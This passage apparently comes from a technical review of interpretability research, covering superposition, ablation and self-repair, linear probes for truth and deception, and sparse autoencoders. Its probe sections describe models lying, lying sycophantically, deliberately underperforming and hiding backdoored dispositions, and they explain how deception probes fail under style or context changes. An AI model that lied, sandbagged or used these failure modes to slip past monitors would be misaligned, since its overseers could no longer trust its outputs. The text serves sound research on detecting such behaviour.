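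These theorems assume a passive observer who only receives samples, but the reader of an honest network can also choose inputs and inspect weights. Shi and colleagues describe a method that Liu published in 2026 for functions that add up many terms, each depending on the input along one direction. The method recovers those directions from noisy outputs on chosen inputs, even when there are more directions than dimensions. It works only under certain conditions, and a deep network is not a single sum of this kind.

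### When several dictionaries fit

A dictionary can reconstruct every activation perfectly and still be the wrong one. Suppose a bank's model has a feature for loans, with direction $w_L$, and one for mortgages, with direction $w_M$. Every mortgage is a loan, so messages about mortgages produce $w_L + w_M$ and messages about other loans produce $w_L$. A different dictionary, containing $w_L$ and the combined direction $w_L + w_M$, reconstructs every activation just as well. It needs only one active direction per message, whereas the true dictionary needs two for mortgages, so a method that rewards sparsity will select the wrong dictionary. Its "loan" direction will be inactive whenever the loan is a mortgage. This error is called absorption.

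Shi and colleagues summarize two theoretical studies of this kind of failure. Cui and colleagues (2025) solved for the best possible sparse autoencoders in certain settings and found that these autoencoders recover the true features only when the features are extremely sparse. Tang and colleagues (2026) analysed sparse autoencoders, transcoders (which imitate what a layer computes) and crosscoders (which cover several layers at once). They showed that the training objectives can leave the features undetermined, and identified those objectives as the source of absorption and of learned directions that never activate.

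If these results carry over to large models, more data and better optimisation would not be enough, because the objective itself can favour the wrong answer. But the results hold within mathematical models of the activations, and Shi and colleagues caution that they do not prove that every trained dictionary fails in these ways. They also cite a guarantee by Chen and colleagues (2025) that a modified sparse autoencoder recovers the features, under that paper's assumptions about the activations.

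### Computing with mixed features

The discussion so far concerns stored features, but a network also has to compute new features from them. For example, a model might route a message to a French-speaking mortgage adviser only if the features "is in French" and "mentions a mortgage" are both active.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, asked how few neurons one layer needs to compute the AND of every pair among $n$ features, if at most a fixed number are active at once. The obvious method gives each pair its own neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$, and needs about $n^2/2$ neurons. Their layer instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so a neuron fires when at least two of its features are active. To read "French and mortgage", one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both features.

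If both features of a pair are active, each neuron connected to both outputs at least 1. If only one is active, each of these neurons outputs zero unless it is also connected to some other active feature. On average $\log^4 n$ neurons are connected to both features, and only about $\log^6 n/\sqrt m$ of them are also connected to a given third feature. The errors therefore shrink as the layer width $m$ grows, and a width of order $\log^8 n/\epsilon^2$ is enough. The construction still works when the inputs are themselves in superposition, at a width of roughly $\sqrt n/\epsilon^2$ (the paper's abstract gives a weaker figure, $n^{2/3}$).

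These statements describe growth and are of little use for judging practical sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that $\log_2^8 n$ is about $2.5\times10^{10}$ for a million features, before any constants. Using one neuron per pair of features would take $5\times10^{11}$ neurons.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a linear readout can recover every pairwise AND from a wide enough layer even if its weights are random and untrained. The readout for a pair adds the neurons that both features push in the same direction and subtracts the rest. A probe that successfully detects "French and mortgage" may therefore be detecting a by-product of random weights that the model never uses.

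Computing a chosen set of new features takes more neurons than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) considers a layer that computes $n'$ pairwise ANDs, where the pairs are arbitrary and the parameters must specify them. Storing $n'$ outputs takes only about $\log n'$ dimensions if few are active at once. Computing them takes at least on the order of $n'\log n'$ bits of parameters and, for a fixed number of layers and bits per weight, at least about $\sqrt{n'\log n'}$ neurons.

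The argument works by counting. Suppose a layer has a million input features and computes a million ANDs. There are about $2^{20.4\text{ million}}$ ways to choose which pairs to combine, and each choice needs different parameters, so the parameters must hold at least 20.4 million bits. With one square table of 8-bit weights, that requires at least about 1,600 neurons. Storing the million outputs takes about 1,030 neurons under the formula for every input, if at most two are active. With a billion inputs and a billion ANDs, storing the outputs takes about 1,470 neurons, while computing them takes at least about 62,000.

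Adler and Shavit also built networks that nearly reach this limit, with about $\sqrt{n'}\log n'$ neurons. These networks make no errors, so many can run one after another without interference building up. They use different techniques depending on how many outputs each input affects. Each input that affects few outputs is assigned a small group of neurons, and these groups overlap.

Hänni and colleagues' layer computes about $n^2/2$ ANDs with roughly $\sqrt n$ neurons. This is consistent with the limit because the layer always computes the same function, so no parameters have to record which pairs were chosen.

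### How short can a faithful explanation be?

The counting argument also applies to explanations. An explanation that lets someone work out every output of the layer must specify which of the $2^{20.4\text{ million}}$ functions the layer computes. Fewer than one in a thousand of these functions has a description more than ten bits shorter than 20.4 million bits. For the rest, an explanation of this one layer would take about 850 pages, at 3,000 characters a page and 8 bits a character, however good the tools or the reader.

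This gives the weaker form of the reply a firm but limited basis. It applies to arbitrary choices of pairs, and a network that has learned a regular pattern may have a short explanation. For example, Hänni and colleagues' function can be described as "compute the AND of every pair." The limit is also weaker if the explanation can contain mistakes. Adler and Shavit's bound of order $n'\log n'$ allows errors but counts the order of the outputs as part of the task. If the order does not matter and errors are still allowed, the bound falls to order $n'$ bits.

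A complete account of arbitrary facts, such as which person works for which company, has to be long because such facts do not compress. How much the length matters depends on the reader's task. Given a million rules of the form "French and mortgage", a reader with a question about one concept could look up the relevant lines. Length is a serious obstacle for someone who wants to rule out a disposition, because they must consider how all the rules interact.

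The bound also concerns only how long the explanation must be, not how hard it is to find. Researchers could still read the small networks trained on logical formulas directly from their weights. The cryptographic results concern the difficulty of finding an explanation.

### Do trained networks compute this way?

These constructions show what weights could do, but gradient descent may never find such weights. The best-studied test, whose interpretation is disputed, uses networks with 50 neurons and 100 features. An apparent advantage of shared computation disappeared once researchers removed a linear term from the task. The details reported by Shi and colleagues partly support both sides.

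The linear term came from the network's design. Braun and colleagues had added a connection that carried the input past the neurons and a fixed random matrix that mixed the features slightly. Bhagat and colleagues showed that fitting this network was equivalent to fitting $\mathrm{ReLU}(f) + Mf$, where $M$ is the accidental mixing. The advantage was largest when the mixing had a scale of about 0.03, and it disappeared when networks trained with the mixing were retrained without it. The trained weights were concentrated along the 50 strongest directions of $M$. A hand-built network that used the mixing reproduced the overall pattern but did not match the trained loss, so the mechanism is not fully explained.

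Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's networks are better evidence that shared computation can arise. They shared neurons without the mixing once training penalized large errors more heavily. They handled all the features about equally well, and the result held across ten random starting points. To test their explanation, the researchers moved the pattern of activity that one feature produced to the neurons belonging to another. In every pair they tested, the network's strongest output switched to the other feature. A description of the weights with three adjustable numbers came within a factor of 1.13 of the trained network's loss, while simpler baselines had losses at least 26 times as high. The trained network's outputs still rose only about 0.81 for every unit they should have risen.

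Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its features, using fewer neurons than features, and it learned to share neurons among them. In one arrangement they traced, a feature wrongly excites an unrelated output, and another neuron cancels the error. The logic networks of Adler, Alistarh and Shavit also have overlapping groups of neurons like those Adler and Shavit had designed by hand. But nobody has shown that large language models rely on shared computation to the degree the constructions allow.

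## What does redundant computation do to attempts at explanation?

Redundant computation makes the usual test of a part's importance unreliable. Researchers ablate (switch off) a part and infer its job from how the output changes. If another part can do the same job, the output barely changes and the ablated part looks unimportant. Experiments on language models have repeatedly found this pattern, but recent work suggests that the ablation itself causes some of the apparent compensation by other parts.

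### Two parts that can each do the job

Suppose a bank's model has two parts, A and B, and each can make the model reply in French to a French message. The table compares this arrangement with three others. A 1 means the model still replies in French.

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The job takes both parts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
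| Only B matters | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither part matters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing just one of two parts gives the same result whether either part alone is enough to produce the behavior or neither part matters. Only removing both distinguishes the two cases.

There are $2^n - 1$ ways to remove one or more of $n$ parts. The language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which are units that carry information from earlier words to later ones. There are 144 ways to remove a single head, 10,296 ways to remove a pair, 487,344 ways to remove three, and about $2.2\times10^{43}$ possible removals in all.

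One shortcut is to remove parts one at a time and put back any whose removal changes the output. If removing more parts never repairs the output, $n$ trials are enough to find a set that preserves the output and has no unnecessary parts. But this finds only one such set, and if any 10 of 20 parts were enough, there would be 184,756. Someone who removed A first would end up with B and conclude that A had no role. The opposite test, which starts with everything switched off and restores each part on its own, reveals both A and B but misses parts that work only together.

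### Backup parts in language models

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) encountered this problem in GPT-2 small. The paper studied unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". On average, the model's logit for the right name was 3.56 higher than for the wrong one. Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities.

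Wang and colleagues found three attention heads that copy the right name to the output, and called them name movers. When they replaced the output of all three with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%, because other heads now supplied the name. They picked out the eight most influential of these heads and called them backup name movers. Only four of the eight closely resembled the name movers before the replacement.

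Their complete explanation covered 26 heads, which kept 87% of the lead with all the others switched off. To check for missing parts, they removed the same heads from the explanation and from the full model and compared the results. Since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, they could try only a few. Random subsets and whole groups of similar heads produced little disagreement. But when they searched for the subsets that produced the most, they found a disagreement of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original lead. An explanation can therefore pass many random checks and still leave out computation that the model can use.

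In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each attention layer, they measured how much the layer's own output raised the logit of the model's answer, and how much that logit fell when they replaced the output with the layer's output on other prompts. The fall should be at least as large as the rise, because replacing the output may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and some late layers of neurons, which normally push the answer's logit down, pushed it down less. At the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

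Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text, including a million tokens for one model. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. The study found self-repair in several families of models. It was usually partial and varied a lot from token to token, and sometimes the model predicted better without the head. The study also noted that a few parts matter far more than the rest, so the important ones often still look important even when removing them greatly understates their effect.

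### How much repair comes from the ablation?

Some of the repair is a side effect of rescaling. Before a language model computes its logits, it divides its activations by a number that grows with their size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the amplification is 2%. The new logit is $(10 - 0.5)\times 1.02 = 9.69$, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other part of the model has compensated for the missing head. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling explains up to about 30% of self-repair on average, and treated the figure as a rough guide.

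The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the missing output. Replacing a head's output with zeros changes the overall size of the activations more than other replacements do. For one head that Rushing and Nanda tested, this sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. More generally, an ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce and that it was not trained to handle.

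A part can also appear to have a backup when a later part was only cancelling some of its effect. Suppose one part adds 1 to a logit and a later part subtracts 0.7 in response. If you remove the first part, the subtraction disappears too, and the logit falls by only 0.3. This looks like 70% repair, although nothing has replaced the missing part. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave this way, though which neurons did so varied from one prompt to another.

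Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of standing response accounts for self-repair in general. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of switching these neurons off, they adjusted the neurons' signal in steps. On their scale $\lambda$, 1 is the signal's normal value, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later part contributed to the verdict and fitted

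$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A true backup would contribute the same amount until the signal failed and then switch on, while a part that responds in proportion to the signal gives a straight line. When $\gamma$ is negative, the part's support for the verdict rises as the signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a counterweight. Of the 81 later parts they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at other settings, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary and John task followed the same linear pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

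This helps people who interpret networks, because the response exists before anyone ablates anything. Ahmad and colleagues used the weights alone to predict which parts would respond most strongly, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. But they chose the later parts because those parts' weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. Their main evidence also comes from one kind of question and one position in the text, so other tasks may still have true backups.

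They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they audited, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The difference may come from the method, since replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the activations the way removing a head does.

### Why training leaves spare capacity

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout causes the backup behaviour. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of the network at each step, which favours networks that can work without any one part. It can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model that DeepMind trained without dropout. They suggested, but did not test, that the training steps themselves occasionally break parts of the network, so that tolerance to damage helps during training.

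Another explanation involves residual connections, through which each layer adds its output to a running total that every later layer can read. Rushing and Nanda describe a hypothesis in which this total is an estimate of the answer that each layer refines. If an early head fails to supply "Mary", a later head can detect from the total that a name is missing and supply it. In support, they report that the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, and that these heads began copying names in the Mary and John task when given the running total that the main name movers normally read. However, some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to have backups.

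Neither explanation involves concealment, so redundancy does not contradict the optimists' point that gradient descent is not trying to hide anything. Training keeps the backup heads because they do useful work on other text. Wang and colleagues thought training was unlikely to favour exact duplicates, and expected redundancy to appear mainly when researchers study one narrow task.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) propose a more troubling possibility, the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. They suggest that ordinary training tends to split what should be one function into separate, partly redundant pieces, which then interfere with other functions that should be independent. For example, a bank's model might recognise French in formal letters with one piece and in text messages with another. Someone who studied only letters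 could explain the first piece correctly and still be wrong about how the model recognises French. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that such faults are largely invisible in a network's performance on ordinary data, because two networks can give the same answers on that data but react differently to an intervention. The hypothesis draws on observations from research on evolving neural networks, and how far it holds for large language models remains open.

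### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

If ablations can mislead, researchers might check an explanation by using it to change the network. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly. GPT-J is a language model with 6 billion weights. To locate a fact such as "Paris is located in France", they added noise to the model's representation of "Paris" until the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Separately, they rewrote the weights of a single layer to make the model give a false answer.

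Edits did not work best where the first method located a fact, although they should have if that method shows where facts are stored. At the editing method's default layer, the correlation between the location results and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the location results raised this to 94.8%.

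Those percentages partly reflect how well the edits worked everywhere. Average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for a fact's location to explain. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. This does not show that GPT-J stores each fact in many places, because an edit could also work by adding a strong new answer without touching the old one.

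### Dividing the weights into parts

Part of the trouble may be that researchers remove the wrong units. A head or a layer is a unit of the network's design, and training may spread one computation over several of them. Parameter decomposition lets a method find the units instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines the aim as writing the network's weights as a sum of components,

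$$\theta = \sum_c P_c,$$

such that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the approach less costly and less sensitive to its settings, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a new version to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights.

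The 2026 method labels components as important or unimportant for each input, and removing the unimportant ones in any combination, fully or partly, must not change the output. In the French example, the method can't label both A and B unimportant, because removing both would lose the French reply. But if it labels A important, removing B doesn't change the output. Since the method is also designed to label as few components important as possible, its explanation of that message may leave out B. It does better with two components that cancel each other out. Removing both doesn't change the output but removing only one does, so the method has to label both important.

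Bushnaq and colleagues ended up with about 10,000 components in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 per token. Their analysis also showed that spread-out computation can sometimes be understood. One pair of components makes the model attend to recent words in several heads at once. Studying the heads separately would have shown several partial versions of this single mechanism.

There are again too many combinations to check every removal, so Bushnaq and colleagues used random removals and a search for the most damaging ones. They measured damage by how far the model's predictions moved, on a scale where zero means no change. The damage was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320 steps, so removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant components still changes the output drastically. They don't think a decomposition should withstand every such search, because a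 search can exploit tiny amounts of interference from components that are otherwise idle. But they don't know how much resistance is enough.

These damaging removals never happen when the model runs with all its weights, so they do not reveal a hidden behaviour. They matter because Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model, which is what someone needs to rule out a disposition. Combining them works only if the components left out of one explanation do no harm when another explanation includes them.

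## Why can a linear probe find a concept that no single neuron shows?

A linear probe reads every neuron in a layer at once, so a concept that is faint in each neuron can be clear in their weighted sum. This makes checking for a named concept the easiest of the four reading tasks. The success of probes is also direct evidence that trained networks do not scramble everything they store the way encryption does, although probes often fail when conditions change.

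### How researchers train a probe

A probe for French learns from activations $h$ at a chosen layer, each labelled as coming from a French text ($y=1$) or not ($y=0$). The probe computes a score $s = v\cdot h + b$, with one weight in $v$ for each neuron and a constant $b$. The logistic function turns the score into a probability, $q = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and training adjusts $v$ and $b$ to reduce the average of

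$$-\,y\log q-(1-y)\log(1-q).$$

The language model's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. A model produces one activation per token, so the simplest probes average the score over all the tokens of a text. An even simpler method skips the training and sets $v$ to the average activation on French texts minus the average on other texts.

Most studies report a probe's AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples higher than positive ones.

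### Signal and interference

Shi and colleagues split the score (leaving out $b$) into three terms. If $w_F$ is the French direction, $f_F$ its value, and $w_j$ and $f_j$ the directions and values of the other features, then

$$v\cdot h = (v\cdot w_F)\,f_F + \sum_{j\neq F}(v\cdot w_j)\,f_j + v\cdot\xi .$$

The first term is the signal, the sum is the interference, and $\xi$ is whatever part of the activation no feature accounts for.

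Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, all feature directions are random with length 1, and 20 features besides French are active with value 1. Ignore $\xi$ and let the probe use the French direction itself, $v = w_F$. A French text then gives a signal of 1. Each of the other 20 directions typically overlaps with the French one by about $1/\sqrt{1000}\approx 0.032$, and since the signs are mixed, the overlaps typically add up to only about

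$$\sqrt{20/1000}\approx 0.14 .$$

With the threshold halfway, at 0.5, the probe makes a mistake only when interference in the wrong direction is more than 3.5 times its typical size, which happens for about 2 texts in 10,000.

A typical neuron detects French far less well than the probe, with an AUROC of only 0.56. French typically changes the neuron's activation by 0.032, while the other 20 features together change it by about 0.14. This interference is as large as in the probe, but the signal is about 30 times weaker. The probe weights each neuron by how French affects it, so a thousand small contributions from French add up to 1, while those from any other feature mostly cancel.

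The probe also needs few examples in this idealised layer. With $n$ texts of each kind and $k$ other active features, the difference between the two averages equals the French direction plus a random error of length about $\sqrt{2k/n}$. With 40 texts of each kind, the error is as long as the French direction, but because it points in a random direction, it raises the interference only from 0.14 to 0.2.

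### Where the arithmetic breaks down

With 250 other features active, interference reaches 0.5 and the probe misclassifies about one text in six. A single strong feature can also raise the error rate. If one of the 20 features has a value of 10 instead of 1, the interference is 0.34 and the error rate is about 7%.

Trained networks also use their dimensions unevenly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that the activations they studied had fewer than 100 effective dimensions, although the layer had 8,192 dimensions. If the 20 random directions had only 100 dimensions to share, interference would be 0.45 and the probe would misread about 13% of texts.

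The calculation also assumes that overlaps have mixed signs, which may not be true for an unusual input. If the layer stores a million features and the 20 that overlap most with French are all active, they add about 2.7 to the score of an English text.

Training can reduce interference because the probe's weights don't have to match the French direction and can tilt away from a feature that often interferes. For the probe to learn this, the labelled texts must include that feature both with and without French. If every French text in the training data mentions euros and no other text does, the data doesn't separate the two concepts, and the probe may respond to euros. Many failures in practice have this cause.

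### Neurons for phrases and languages

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, measured how many neurons a probe needs by limiting each probe to at most $k$ neurons and varying $k$ from 256 down to 1. They tested more than 100 features, such as the language of a text or the part of speech of a word, in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

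Gurnee and colleagues searched the early layers of language models for neurons that respond to "social security" but not to "social" followed by a different word or "security" preceded by one. Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. The researchers then added up the activations of three such neurons from one layer, and the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase they observed. Each neuron responds to a different set of unrelated phrases, so only "social security" activates all three strongly. They believed this was the first example of neurons sharing features in this way in a real language model.

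They found single neurons in the middle layers that were active almost only on French text, so detecting French took less averaging across neurons. But they stress that it is extremely hard to prove that a neuron responds to nothing else, because a rare second feature would hardly ever appear in a random sample.

### Probes for truth

Ying and colleagues wrote true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Their probes on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, had an AUROC above 0.95 on the type they were trained on and transferred well to the other four.

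Probes trained on one type of lying transferred badly to two others, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, sycophantic lying, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the second, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, so there was a shared direction that training on one type had failed to find.

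Other work on truth probes has produced mixed results. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that they generalise well, while *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on a single task generalise poorly across layers, instructions and levels of difficulty. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), linear probes also often fail when statements switch from affirmative to negated, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" activate similar neurons.

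A direction can even reverse during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and added a few examples, the probe scored the incorrect answers as more factual than the correct ones.

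They retrained the probe to withstand this trick and then replayed longer conversations, including one in which the model makes claims about chakras and finally calls itself a god. Scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions related to the conversation reversed. The effect was much weaker when the model read a science-fiction story presented as a story.

### Probes for deception

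In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained deception probes on four sizes of the Gemma 3 model, using answers the models gave when told to be honest or to lie. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size. When the models answered in other styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's, the probes for the largest model fell to chance. Kumar then added four of the eight styles to the training data, and the new probes reached an average AUROC of 0.983 on the other four, so the information needed to detect deception was already in the activations.

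It is less clear that the information was about deception. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct because the model had failed to lie, and the probes scored these as highly as real lies. The probes may have detected an intention to lie or merely the instruction to lie.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, designed tests to separate such possibilities. They asked three models about 100 questions for each of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses. For each question they had a true answer from the model as an ordinary assistant and a false one from the model in character.

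Most earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But a probe can easily pass this test using the prompt alone, since the prompt shows which answer is false. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt.

In another test, the true answer broke an instruction. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, and it gave either "(13)" or "[11]". The table shows results for Llama 3.3.

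| What the probe was trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
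| True and false statements, some of them breaking instructions (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The values near zero in the last column mean that the probes tracked obedience. In their training data, lying usually went together with breaking a rule the model normally follows, so the probes scored a wrong answer that followed instructions as honest. The new probe used the same kind of classifier as most of the others, but its training data separated truth from obedience.

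Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to remove that confusion. The 0.976 is better evidence, since none of its training data involved characters. They expect that other misleading correlations remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for known confusions, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

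Developers already use probes, even though they are fragile. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has deployed a version of them. Probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. One likely reason is that they averaged scores across tokens. If 10 tokens score 1 and the other 9,990 score 0, the average is 0.001. A probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead avoids this dilution. Kramár and colleagues also passed uncertain cases, fewer than 10% of inputs, to a language model. The combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone.

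### What a working probe rules out

Cryptographers call two collections of objects indistinguishable if no efficient test can tell them apart noticeably better than chance. If $T$ is a test that returns 1 for "French" and 0 otherwise, then

$$\bigl|\Pr[T(h)=1\mid \text{French}]-\Pr[T(h)=1\mid \text{not French}]\bigr|$$

must be negligible for every efficient $T$, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the size of the problem.

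A probe is an efficient test because it needs only one multiplication per neuron, and standard methods find good weights quickly. If a probe has AUROC $A$, then at some threshold its true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by at least $1-\sqrt{2(1-A)}$, which is 0.68 for an AUROC of 0.95. "Negligible" has no strict meaning for a single network of fixed size, but 0.68 is large by any standard. Activations for true and false statements of the types Ying and colleagues tested are therefore easy to tell apart, as are activations with and without any other concept that has a working probe.

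This is strong evidence against the idea that superposition makes everything in a network unreadable. There is a reason to expect it: like a linear probe, the neurons in the next layer take weighted sums of the activations, so it helps the network to store features in a form that weighted sums can recover. Vompa suggested that transformers might decode features adaptively, in which case a linear probe could miss them.

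Working probes show that particular concepts are readable, but they don't rule out other content in the network. Probes for French, mortgages and income could work very well on a backdoored loan classifier, and the 2022 theorems concern telling such a network from a clean one. The concepts tested are also a biased sample, because researchers choose ones they can already name and label, and these may be easier to read than the rest.

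Dispositions are the hardest concepts to probe for, because training a probe requires activations from cases where the tendency is present. If a model would give away another customer's details only after some odd French message that nobody has found, the researcher has no positive examples.

Researchers can get round this by training models to lie and testing probes on them. But *Did you lie?* (2026) cites an earlier warning that these models may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about, and its own experiments add evidence for it. If they don't hold those beliefs, some statements in the test data are wrongly labelled as lies.

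### Labels, use and absence

Even for an ordinary concept, the labels determine what the probe finds. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are random words, the probe may simply detect people. If they are names of other people, it may detect anything political, including "the Democratic Party". In another case, a neuron scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure for detecting the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare in the random negative examples to expose the mistake.

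Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. A probe's accuracy supports only the lowest two, which are that the information is present and that a certain kind of decoder can read it. To show that the network uses the information, a researcher has to change the feature and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

Ying and colleagues did this on a smaller Llama model with 1,024 factual questions. Pushing the model along directions specific to one type of truth raised its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones by 0.05 on a logarithmic scale. Pushing it along the general truth direction lowered the preference by 0.07, although that direction was readable across all the types. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. The effects were small, and factual questions may have favoured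 the specific directions.

A probe can also fail when the information is there. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) applied a deception probe to three new situations, two involving insider trading and one in which a model deliberately underperforms. Its AUROCs were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained directly on each situation, using only 100 directions of the activation space, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869.

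According to research cited in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a change of context rotates and rescales the truth direction instead of destroying it, so a probe trained in the old context points the wrong way. An AUROC far below 0.5 supports this explanation, since the probe that scored 0.032 in the table would have scored 0.968 with its sign reversed.

A researcher can check whether a failed probe missed a concept the model does represent by training a new probe on the cases where the first one failed. This requires labelled examples of those cases, which nobody has for behaviour that hasn't been seen.

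## How much of a trained network can be read without knowing what to look for?

Researchers can find many understandable concepts in a network without naming them in advance, but they can't find all of them. In the best results on large models, the main tools reproduced most of the variation in a layer's activations, and researchers who used them to explain the model's computation found their explanations satisfactory for about a quarter of prompts. Better tools would close part of this gap.

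### How a sparse autoencoder learns

A probe needs labelled examples, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs only activations. Researchers run a model on a large amount of text and record the activation $x$ at one layer for every token. The autoencoder's encoder turns $x$ into a long list of numbers,

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_i\cdot x + b_i),$$

and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ as a weighted sum of learned directions,

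$$\hat x = c + \sum_i z_i d_i .$$

The list is usually many times longer than $x$. Its entries are called latents, a name that leaves open whether they match the features the network uses. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert ,$$

averaged over the tokens. The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, and the other term is a penalty on activity. Including the length of $d_i$ stops the autoencoder from avoiding the penalty with small values of $z_i$ and long directions.

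Suppose an activation consists of one direction of length 1 with value $a$, and a latent represents it with value $z$. The loss is $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is lowest at $z=a-\lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. The penalty thus produces sparsity by setting weak latents to zero, but it also makes strong ones too low by $\lambda/2$. Newer designs avoid this error in different ways. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest values for each token.

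After training, researchers have to work out what each latent means, usually by having a language model read the texts that activate it most and write a description. They then test whether a model can use the description to predict which other texts activate the latent.

### Latents in a production model

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Each reproduced at least 65% of the variance of the activations, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token.

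One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others responded to the same concept in several languages, or to both insecure code and abstract discussions of security flaws. Templeton and colleagues also found latents related to deception, power-seeking and flattery, and setting such latents to chosen values changed the model's output in the expected direction. They warn that a model can represent the concept of lying without itself lying.

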